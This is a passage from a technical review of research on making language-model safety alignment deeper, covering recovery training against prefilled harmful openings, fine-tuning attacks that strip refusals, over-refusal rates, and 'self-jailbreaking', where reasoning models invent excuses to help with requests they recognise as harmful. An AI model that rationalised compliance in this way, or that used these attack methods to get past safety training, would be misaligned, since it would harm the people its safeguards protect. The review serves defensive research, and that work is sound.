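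Practice with planted openings also improved safety on WildJailbreak, which uses disguised requests and no planted openings. Peng and colleagues had people rate 250 responses to check GPT-4o, the automated judge. The human safety scores were 82.0 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 92.8 for RECAP, very close to GPT-4o's.

It is harder to estimate how much RECAP reduces over-refusal. On XSTest, RECAP beats ordinary reinforcement learning by almost 14 points in the 8B model, but the ordinary version did unusually badly there. When the researchers replaced the detailed safety score with a simple safe-or-unsafe reward, the ordinary version scored 89.20 and RECAP scored 95.20. The 14B model showed no difference. RECAP probably reduces over-refusal in some settings, and it doesn't improve safety by refusing more harmless requests.

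### When every harmful request starts badly

Peng and colleagues varied the share of harmful requests given a bad opening to test whether every harmful request should have one. They used the 8B model, left out the maths problems and gave no flawed openings for harmless requests.

| Harmful requests with a bad opening | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, bad opening | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
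| 0% | 99.04 | 87.54 | 69.15 | 90.40 |
| 25% | 99.36 | 95.21 | 67.15 | 96.00 |
| 50% | 98.72 | 96.46 | 79.25 | 92.00 |
| 75% | 99.04 | 96.81 | 85.79 | 91.16 |
| 100% | 98.72 | 97.44 | 80.40 | 89.80 |

They conclude that at 100% the model fails to learn how to begin safe reasoning by itself. This makes sense because every harmful request in training comes with an opening that earns no credit, so the model is never trained to write a safe one.

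The results support a milder version of that conclusion. The WildJailbreak score drops by about five points between 75% and 100%, but it is still 11 points above ordinary reinforcement learning. There is no clear effect on plain requests, because each of the five versions fails on only two to four of the 313. Counting how often each version starts its own trace safely would test the explanation directly.

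The model does surprisingly well on ordinary requests, even though it has not practised their openings. Learning to notice harm after 500 bad words apparently also helps it notice harm at the first word. *ShallowDefend* found a similar effect in the other direction. Practising either skill seems to help with the other, but only partly. A developer who wants both an early safety judgment and recovery should therefore let the model write its own opening in a good share of the training outputs. Qi and colleagues used normal openings for half of their safety examples, and RECAP does the same in its main experiments.

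The 25% row suggests that recovery from planted openings is easier to teach than resistance to WildJailbreak prompts. The 25% share raised the score after a bad opening by almost eight points but didn't improve the WildJailbreak score. Helpfulness also fell as the share rose from 25% to 100%. In this experiment, the model practised switching only from compliance to refusal, so it may have learned to favour refusal in general. That is a good reason to include mistaken refusals in the training too, as the full method does.

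### When the supplied opening is safe

The next ablation is more directly relevant to early safety judgments. Peng and colleagues trained the 8B model with unsafe openings, safe openings taken from STAR-1's example traces, or no openings. The bottom row repeats the untrained model's scores for comparison.

| Supplied opening | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, bad opening | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
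| Unsafe | 98.05 | 96.81 | 89.50 | 91.55 |
| None | 97.44 | 82.42 | 63.40 | 92.00 |
| Safe | 71.88 | 57.83 | 33.85 | 96.60 |
| (Untrained model) | 57.83 | 45.05 | 24.40 | 90.40 |

Training with safe openings gave much worse results than training with none. The researchers think this is because the model can earn a high reward just by continuing a safe trace, so it doesn't learn to correct an unsafe one.

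The model in this experiment read safe openings but was never trained to write them, because training gave credit only to the text after the opening. The result therefore doesn't show that training good openings undermines recovery. Giving credit to the opening as well would have changed little, since all 16 outputs share it and their advantages add up to zero, so the training signals on it would nearly cancel. DAPO would also have discarded many of these groups because their outputs were uniformly good. The model seems to have learned very little, and its safety scores are closer to the untrained model's than to those of ordinary reinforcement learning.

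This explanation is incomplete if only half of the harmful requests had a supplied opening, as in the main experiments. The other half should still have taught the model a lot, so something about the safe openings must have interfered.

If a developer inserts a safety reminder at the start of each trace and optimises only what follows, the model practises neither making the early safety judgment nor recovering from a bad start. SafePath trains the reminder's tokens directly, which gives the model practice at the early judgment but not at recovery. To add recovery, a developer could train the early judgment first and then run reinforcement learning with a mixture of the model's own openings and deliberately bad ones. The ablations suggest that the two kinds of training are compatible, although neither tests that exact combination.

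### Corrections later in the trace

A model trained with RECAP could learn simply to start self-reflecting at the exact point where the supplied text ends. To check for this, Peng and colleagues located the first sign of self-reflection in the text the model wrote after a bad opening. It fell in the first quarter of that text in 31.1% of cases, the second in 32.1%, the third in 24.8% and the last in 12.0%. If the model had learned only to react to the end of the supplied text, most of these first signs should have come immediately.

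RECAP also makes the model reconsider more often when its reasoning trace hasn't been altered. On WildJailbreak, 74.2% of the traces contained self-reflection, compared with 43.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The answers also became safer, but the reflections may not be why, since Ri and colleagues found that most visible changes of stance don't affect the answer. Cutting and resampling the traces would test whether the reflections were responsible.

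One example shows why late corrections are useful. A user asks for 3D-printing designs and hides the name of a gun part behind unusual characters. Both trained models work out what the characters mean, but the one with ordinary training keeps helping, while the RECAP model notices that the designs could be illegal and changes course. It made its early judgment before it knew what the user wanted, so judging safety earlier wouldn't help unless the model also decoded the characters earlier.

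### Stress tests

The researchers also gave the attacker control of the entire reasoning trace, so the model could recover only in its answer. On StrongREJECT, the 8B model stayed safe 98.08% of the time after RECAP and 70.29% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The figures for the 14B model were 96.49% and 73.48%. Models trained with RECAP therefore don't need further reasoning to recover, perhaps because the reward always depended on the answer.

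In another test, the attacker repeatedly told the 8B model to start over and supplied the bad opening again. After three rounds, the safety score was 97.44 with RECAP and 69.65 without it. The method also worked on Qwen3-4B with training openings from a small Llama model, so the openings needn't come from a related model.

Disguised and optimised requests were harder. The 8B model had seen none of these attacks in training:

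| Attack | Untrained | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request disguised as code (three versions) | 16.15–29.81 | 51.92–63.08 | 78.85–84.81 |
| Request rewritten and nested in another task | 27.88 | 61.15 | 84.04 |
| Optimised text added to the request | 30.19 | 70.96 | 88.08 |

RECAP is much better than the alternative, but 12% to 21% of these attacks still succeed, compared with 1.3% when someone supplies a bad opening for a plain request. The supplied openings came from a weak 1.5B model and weren't designed to defeat RECAP, and the harmful requests were undisguised. A model that recovers almost every time under those conditions may be much less reliable when it has misunderstood the request. The earlier worry that a model's own mistakes are harder to correct than imposed ones seems justified.

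RECAP's reward and its main safety tests also consider only the final answer, so they miss any dangerous details in the trace.

### Matching the reasoning to the risk

In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) focus more on how much a model thinks about safety than on how its trace begins. They argue that one sentence of safety reasoning may be enough for a plain request but not for a complicated attack.

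Their theory treats a request as an average of $k+1$ ideas:

$$x_0=\frac{1}{k+1}(c_0+c_1+\dots+c_k)$$

The idea $c_0$ is harmful, and the other $k$ ideas are harmless wrapping, such as a role-play scenario. In its trace, the model can judge whether individual ideas are safe, and as it writes, it uses these judgments to infer how to treat the whole request. By the theorem, the number of safety judgments needed for a refusal grows at least in proportion to $k$. Intuitively, the harmful idea makes up only $1/(k+1)$ of the request, so each judgment about it has less influence on whether the model refuses. If a plain request needed two such judgments, adding nine harmless ideas would raise the number to about twenty.

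Much of this follows from the assumption that the model judges an average. If it can pick out the harmful idea and judge that alone, one clear judgment may be enough, however much text surrounds it. The RECAP model did roughly this with the gun part.

The researchers also measured how much of Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning was about safety. The three levels come from StrataSword, a set of attacks graded by complexity:

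| Attack level | Average trace | Safety share when the model refused | Safety share when the attack worked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 371 tokens | 55.1% | 27.2% | 9% |
| 2 | 712 tokens | 41.9% | 18.7% | 36% |
| 3 | 1,096 tokens | 24.8% | 6.4% | 58% |

If refusals and failures have traces of similar length, a refusal contains roughly 200 tokens of safety reasoning at level 1 and 270 at level 3, a modest increase. It is also unclear whether the safety reasoning causes the refusal, because a model that is already going to refuse will naturally write more about safety. Adding a safety sentence and resampling from that point would be a better test.

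RAPO's training begins with supervised fine-tuning that moves all the safety reasoning into a paragraph at the start of the trace. This makes the reasoning easy to score and reduces the chance that harmful details appear first. Reinforcement learning then adds two rewards. The first is for the opening paragraph, which gets 1 if it suits the complexity of the request, 0 if it is too thin or too long, and −1 if it isn't about safety. The second is for the final answer, which gets 1 if it refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one, and −1 otherwise. The untrained version of the model judges both.

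On WildJailbreak, attack success fell from 62.3% to 7.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 68.7% to 5.6% in a distilled 1.5B model. Wei and colleagues counted harmful content in the trace as well as the answer, a stricter test than RECAP's. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 0.8% to 9.6% in Qwen3-8B and from 4.0% to 6.4% in the distilled model.

The ablation on Qwen3-1.7B gives only partial support to the theory:

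| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 36.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then the reward for suitable safety reasoning | 34.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then the reward for the right answer | 22.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then both rewards | 15.8% |

(The paper's labels for the two single-reward versions are brief, but this seems to be what they mean.)

Rewarding the right amount of safety reasoning had almost no effect by itself. It helped when the model was also rewarded for its answer, perhaps because the second reward trained the model to act on its safety reasoning. By the end of training, the judge still rated only 39.25% of Qwen3-8B's safety paragraphs as adequate, although the model had become very resistant to attack. So either the judge is too strict or the amount of safety reasoning matters less than the theory implies.

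RAPO is essentially an early safety judgment of adjustable length. It makes the opening more thorough, but the main experiments don't include replaced openings. Every output in the final round of training had a valid safety paragraph, so the model got almost no practice at continuing without one. By the sampling argument, it could recover poorly from a bad opening even though its own openings are excellent. RECAP's bad openings would fit easily into RAPO's reinforcement learning stage, since both methods use versions of the same algorithm.

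### Rewards and divergence along the whole output

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, try to make safety last by rewarding more of the output. Their method, published in November 2026, starts with 100 fine-tuning examples in which a trace assesses the request, identifies the harm and explains why the model should refuse. Reinforcement learning then uses four rewards:

$$R=R_{\text{reasoning}}+R_{\text{harmless}}+R_{\text{consistent}}+R_{\text{useful}}$$

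The terms reward a trace that recognises the risk, an output without harmful content, an answer that follows from the trace, and a refusal that offers safe help. GPT-4o scores each term using guidelines written for that request. The method also drops requests that the model already handles easily. Like RECAP, this keeps failures in the training data, but here they come from harder requests and the model's own openings.

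The results suggest that a reward for the answer may not be enough, because ordinary reinforcement learning can make answers safe without making the traces that lead to them much safer. On a test that scores traces and answers separately, a distilled 7B model trained with GRPO and a single safety reward gave safe answers 98.75% of the time, but only 27.25% of its traces passed. With the four rewards, 98.88% of answers and 77.92% of traces passed.

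The evidence that the alignment extends past the first few tokens is the KL curve described earlier, which stays high throughout the output on safety data. Sun and colleagues call this deep safety alignment.

The curve supports the narrower claim that safety training affected more than the opening. The paper doesn't specify who wrote the measured responses, and if those responses were safe, the curve provides little evidence about recovery. The fine-tuning examples follow a fixed pattern from assessment to refusal. A model that has learned this pattern would differ from the original model for hundreds of tokens, but it might still follow a harmful opening if someone supplied one.

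At position $k$, the curve averages only responses with at least $k$ tokens, so its late part describes the longest responses. A flat curve therefore doesn't mean that the divergence stays constant within any one response.

Even high divergence late in a *harmful* trace might only mean that the trained model moved probability from one harmful continuation to another. The total probability of tokens that begin a correction, such as "But wait, this is illegal", would be more informative. The KL curve of Qi and colleagues was convincing because it came with a prefilling test, and Sun and colleagues report no equivalent.

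The main safety scores for the 7B model match those of a version trained without harmless requests. That version refused 47.67% of harmless requests on average across three test sets, compared with 4.67% for the untrained model. Adding harmless examples to the training data cut this rate to 22.33% but lowered the average safety score from 98.99% to 96.05%. A general tendency to refuse could raise both the safety scores and the divergence on safety data, so the KL curve would be more persuasive if it came from the version with fewer mistaken refusals.

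## Experiments that fine-tune a safety-trained model further

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which determine both how it opens a response and whether it recovers from a bad opening. Further training can therefore change both quantities in the two-quantity model, the probability of a sound opening ($a$) and the probability of recovery ($r$). Prefilling replaces the opening of one output without changing the weights, so it bypasses $a$ and measures $r$. A model that recovers from 96% of replaced openings may do much worse after a customer fine-tunes it to summarise meetings, so the effects of later training need to be tested separately.

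### Six updates on harmful examples

In 2024, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

During fine-tuning, both the loss and its gradient were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones, as shallow alignment predicts. If the model gives a compliant first token a probability of 0.001, the loss there is 6.9. If it gives a typical later token a probability of 0.5, as its base model might, the loss is only 0.7. The fine-tuned model's predictions also differed most from the original model's at the first tokens, so fine-tuning mostly undid safety training at the same positions where that training had acted.

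Fine-tuning on harmless data had the same effect, but weaker. Ten updates on Samsum, a set of dialogue summaries, raised attack success to 22.1%, and more than 600 updates raised it only to 25.5%. Llama 2 tends to open ordinary replies with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the summaries have no such opening. Qi and colleagues suspect that the large updates needed to remove these phrases also damage the refusal openings. Most of the rise came in the first ten updates, which fits this explanation, but they didn't test it directly, for example by adding the usual phrases to the training data. The same kind of training barely changed attack success on Gemma, which went from 1.8% to 2.0%.

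### Restraining the first five tokens

If fine-tuning does its damage at the opening, restraining changes there should preserve safety. Qi and colleagues replaced the usual loss with

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\sum_t\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is a frozen copy from before fine-tuning, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this multiplies the gradient at each token by

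$$w_t=2\sigma\big(\beta_t[\log\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})]\big)$$

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as training makes the token more probable. Once a token has become ten times as probable, the weight is 0.89 if $\beta_t=0.1$, 0.48 if $\beta_t=0.5$ and 0.02 if $\beta_t=2$. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, because the constraint has no effect until the model has begun to change.

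The table shows attack success for Llama-2-7B-Chat with each change alone and with both:

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Gradual start only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Maths problems | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

On dialogue summaries, almost all of the drop from 23.4% to 3.2% comes from the gradual start, and the constraint alone has almost no effect. Qi and colleagues credit the constraint with most of the improvement, which is right only for the harmful examples.

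Concentrating the constraint on early tokens does reduce the harm to task performance. With a strong constraint ($\beta_t=2$) at every position, attack success after harmful training fell to 0.5%, but the model fine-tuned on maths solved only 2.1% of problems, compared with 37.4% when the strong constraint covered only the opening. A moderate constraint ($\beta_t=0.5$) at every position came fairly close to the early-token version, with 7.2% attack success and 34.8% maths accuracy. Extra protection at the opening helps, but a uniform constraint can also work.

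Protecting five tokens works because most of the model's safety depends on them, so the method preserves shallow alignment instead of deepening it. It keeps $a$ high but includes no training that would raise $r$. Someone who prefills the reply can still skip the protected tokens. The constraint also requires control of the training process, which a company running a fine-tuning service has but the developer of an open-weight model doesn't. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites a fine-tuning attack that bypasses defences acting only on the first response tokens.

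### Whether deeper alignment lasts longer

Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on the model they had trained to refuse after harmful openings. Here is its attack success beside the original model's, using ordinary fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning data | Original model | Recovery-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| Maths problems | 3.3% | 0.9% |
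| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

The recovery-trained model held up much better under harmless training but still failed more than half the time after harmful training. It had also received extra safety training, so some of its advantage may come from the amount of safety data and not from depth. Giving the original model the same number of plain refusals would be a fairer comparison. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* found a similar benefit on AdvBench after fine-tuning on everyday instructions, with a score of 4.4 for recovery-trained Llama 2 and 21.4 for the original. (The paper calls this score a "Harmfulness Rejection Rate", but lower is better.)

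These tests all use direct requests, so they can't show whether a model can still recover after starting a harmful reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* comes closest to testing this. It took a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to refuse partway through harmful replies and fine-tuned it on everyday instructions. After only 50 updates, the model's refusal rate when prefilled with 100 harmful tokens fell from 90% to 10%. The models and data differ from Qi and colleagues', but together the results suggest that a model could lose nearly all of its ability to recover and still refuse most direct requests.

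Attempts to repair fine-tuned models show the same gap. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* reports a harmfulness score of 8.1 on direct requests for Llama-3.1-8B with SaLoRA, which is designed to keep fine-tuning updates away from the parts of the weights that matter for safety. Prefilling attacks, apparently on the same model, succeeded 69.3% of the time. The paper's own repair method lowered the direct score to 1.0, but prefilling attacks still succeeded 44.5% of the time, about as often as before fine-tuning. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025), prefilling attacks still succeeded 63.0% of the time against the best of the five methods tested on Llama-3.1-8B.

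During further fine-tuning, the information needed for a safety judgment lasts much longer than the refusals do. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, the probe on reinserted assistant markers still detected more than 99% of 100-token harmful openings after 1,000 fine-tuning updates on harmless data, and about 90% on Gemma after fine-tuning on harmful data.

### What harmless training damages

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that fine-tuning disrupts the link between recognising harm and refusing. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on either 256 or 10,000 examples, which cut the attack success rate to zero. Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 everyday instructions then raised the rate to 85.7% for the model trained on 256 safety examples and 59.6% for the one trained on 10,000, so more safety data helped only a little.

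This training was fairly destructive, and the model with 256 safety examples also dropped from 66.5% to 52.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When the researchers instead used LoRA, a common method that restricts how much the weights can change, attack success reached 24.5% after 100 examples and 58.8% after 5,000. The 85.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a typical customer's fine-tuning.

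To see what fine-tuning had changed, Guo and colleagues converted each layer's activations at the first output position into token scores, as if they came from the last layer. Scores for refusal tokens still rose through the layers of the fine-tuned model, but scores for compliant tokens rose higher. Copying the last layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the gap between refusing and complying. The model computes its next-token probabilities directly from those activations, so copying them would restore nearly the whole gap wherever the damage had occurred. The result therefore doesn't support Guo and colleagues' conclusion that the last layer controls the change.

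The researchers also found that refusal is easy to restore. After the 100-example fine-tuning, ten safety examples brought attack success back to zero. Starting each reply with "I'm sorry", without changing any weights, reduced it from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other. The researchers take this as evidence that the safety knowledge survived. But Qi and colleagues had already made base models, which have no safety training, look safe by starting their replies with a refusal. The "I'm sorry" result shows that the models can still continue a refusal, which they could already do after pre-training.

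The effect of further fine-tuning matters for methods like PreSafe and SafeKey, which strengthen a model's early safety judgment by training its activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes to guide safety training, then fine-tuned the resulting models on 400 harmless conversations. One model's score for harmful answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.09 to 0.83, and another's rose from 0.08 to 0.91. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had conventional safety training, stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. PreSafe and SafeKey also train on written refusals or safe reasoning, which may make their safety training more durable, but these results show that training a judgment into the activations doesn't guarantee that it will last.

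Instilling alignment during pre-training may help more. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that alignment instilled this way remained robust to later fine-tuning on harmless tasks.

### Reasoning past a refusal

Later training can also change how a model responds after it correctly identifies a request as harmful. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied reasoning models that developers had trained on maths, science or code. These models often identify the harm in a plainly harmful request, then generate an unfounded reason to help. When one model was asked for a way to steal customers' credit card details, its reasoning trace described this as a serious crime, then raised the possibility that the user was a security professional testing defences, although the user had said nothing to suggest this.

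Yong and Bach tested nine reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on StrongREJECT and compared each with the model it came from. The original models complied less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning models complied 60% to 95% of the time. GPT-5 labelled the traces for self-jailbreaking, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' own on 250 traces. Self-jailbreaking appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model, which means something else explains much of the increase in compliance.

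Yong and Bach also set a strict threshold for harm, 2 on a five-point scale, whereas Qi and colleagues counted only 5s. Some of the answers counted in the 60% to 95% could therefore be only mildly unsafe.

In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the trace identified the request as harmful or illegal. When asked, three of the models also labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe, but this test, like SafeKey's similar one, included no harmless requests for comparison.

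The researchers examined the activations of s1.1-7B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples. They extracted one direction for compliance and another for perceived harmfulness. At the last token of the request, before any reasoning, s1.1-7B's activations were already much further along the compliance direction than the original Qwen model's. Self-jailbreaking sentences then increased compliance further and reduced perceived harmfulness. When the researchers regenerated a sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, both changes almost disappeared.

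The excuses therefore affect the activations, but they may also partly justify a choice the model was already inclined to make. Esakkiraja and colleagues saw something similar when they steered tool-use decisions and the reasoning traces gave reasons for the new choice. Resampling final answers from the original and regenerated sentences would show how often the excuse decides the outcome. Yong and Bach did show that the outcome could still change after an excuse, since increasing perceived harmfulness right after one produced more refusals.

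To fix this, the researchers mixed 50 safety reasoning examples from STAR-1 into the 1,000 reasoning examples and trained the Qwen model again. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability, although the main results don't include an over-refusal rate. About 37% of its safe outputs still contained self-jailbreaking. If 95 of 100 outputs are safe, the model self-jailbroke in the trace and recovered in about 35 of them, and it failed to recover in at most five other cases. This implies that it recovered from at least 87% of its self-jailbreaks, which were its own mistakes rather than planted ones.

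It is unclear how general the problem is. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned several chat models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. Harmful replies rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B version. A 14B version, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3 3B didn't show this pattern of weaker safety with intact reasoning. Where the pattern appeared, a probe could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy, but a probe for refusal did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a failure of decision rather than perception. The models still didn't fulfil about three quarters of the harmful requests, so their refusals had become harder to predict but had not disappeared.

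Self-jailbreaking is a case that the two-quantity model leaves out, because that model assumes a sound opening never leads to harm. Let $\ell$ be the probability that a trace with a sound opening still ends in compliance. Then

$$\text{harm in ordinary use}=(1-a)(1-r)+a\ell$$

In a hypothetical example with $a=0.98$, $r=0.96$ and $\ell=0$, harm is 0.08%. If harmless reasoning training raises $\ell$ to 0.3 and changes nothing else, harm rises to 29.5%, while the harm rate in a prefilling test stays at 4%. The added harm comes from later reasoning that overturns a correct early judgment, so a firmer early judgment would help. After a replaced opening, however, the model needs to be willing to change course.

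### How the training method shapes refusal inside the model

Shallowness can also mean that refusal depends on only a few parts of the network. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested whether the training method affects this by training three base models in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on replies, supervised fine-tuning on safety reasoning followed by a reply, and ORPO, a form of preference optimisation.

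Each cell gives attack success on StrongREJECT, then over-refusal on XSTest:

| Base model | Replies only | Safety reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3% / 59.6% | 6.7% / 42.8% | 1.2% / 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.4% / 62.4% | 4.3% / 24.0% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Training on reasoning improved both measures in all three models compared with training on replies alone. It helped much less with WildJailbreak's disguised requests, where attack success stayed between 36.6% and 45.3%.

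Nguyen and colleagues compared activations on harmful and harmless requests at each layer to locate refusal, then swapped activations between requests to find which components changed the outcome. In Llama and Qwen, the difference in activations between the two kinds of request peaked in the middle layers after training on replies or with ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after training on reasoning. They interpret the gradual rise as refusal spreading out.

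In the Llama model trained on reasoning, one component in the last layer had by far the largest effect on refusal, while ORPO spread the effect over several components. A signal can evidently build up across many layers and still depend heavily on one component at the end. The comparison of methods is imperfect because the training data differed. The supervised runs used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while the ORPO run used 11,179 preference pairs built from the safety data.

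They conclude that none of the three methods spreads refusal widely, preserves general ability and allows small, targeted corrections all at once. How widely refusal is spread across components is separate from how far it extends along the output. Refusal that depends on one component might be easier for later training to damage, but they didn't fine-tune the models again to test this.

### An experiment that still needs doing

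No published test seems to take a reasoning model trained for early judgment or for recovery, fine-tune it further and then measure both abilities again. *ShallowDefend* repeats Qi and colleagues' tests of refusal openings, prefilling and varied sampling settings, but not their fine-tuning test. The Gemma experiment in *Any-Depth Alignment* is similar, but it uses a chat model and doesn't include early-judgment training.

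The 8B distilled DeepSeek model would be a sensible starting point because SafePath, SafeKey and RECAP all have results for it. Researchers could make four versions: one with ordinary safety training, one with SafeKey, one with RECAP and one with both. All four should have the same amount of safety data and similar over-refusal rates before further fine-tuning. Each version would then undergo two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, one on everyday instructions and one on maths problems with full reasoning traces. The maths data is included because self-jailbreaking arises from that kind of training.

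At several points during fine-tuning, the researchers would measure:

| Quantity | Test on harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Sound openings ($a$) | Let the model write its own traces and judge the first few sentences |
| Recovery ($r$) | Replace the opening of the trace, and separately the opening of the answer, and count safe outcomes |
| Recovery from its own mistakes | Collect bad openings the model wrote and resample from them |
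| Lost refusals ($\ell$) | Resample from sound openings and count harmful outcomes |

They would also need the over-refusal rate at every point. It would help to repeat the first-token probe of Ri and colleagues, using both the original probe and one retrained after fine-tuning. If only the retrained probe works, the early signal is still present but encoded differently. If neither works, the signal is probably gone, at least in a form that a simple classifier can detect.

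StrongREJECT's 313 requests are enough to detect large changes, but a rise in attack success from 5% to 10% would be only about 2.4 standard errors. Results also vary between fine-tuning runs, so each condition needs at least three runs.

The most useful comparison would be between the RECAP version and the version with both kinds of training. If fine-tuning lowers $a$ in both but $r$ stays high, recovery is a second safeguard that can still work when the early judgment is damaged. If $a$ and $r$ fall together, the two abilities probably depend on the same weights, and having both offers less protection than the results before fine-tuning suggest. If $\ell$ rises most in the RECAP version, training to change course may have made the model too willing to abandon a sound refusal, and adding an early judgment would be worthwhile.
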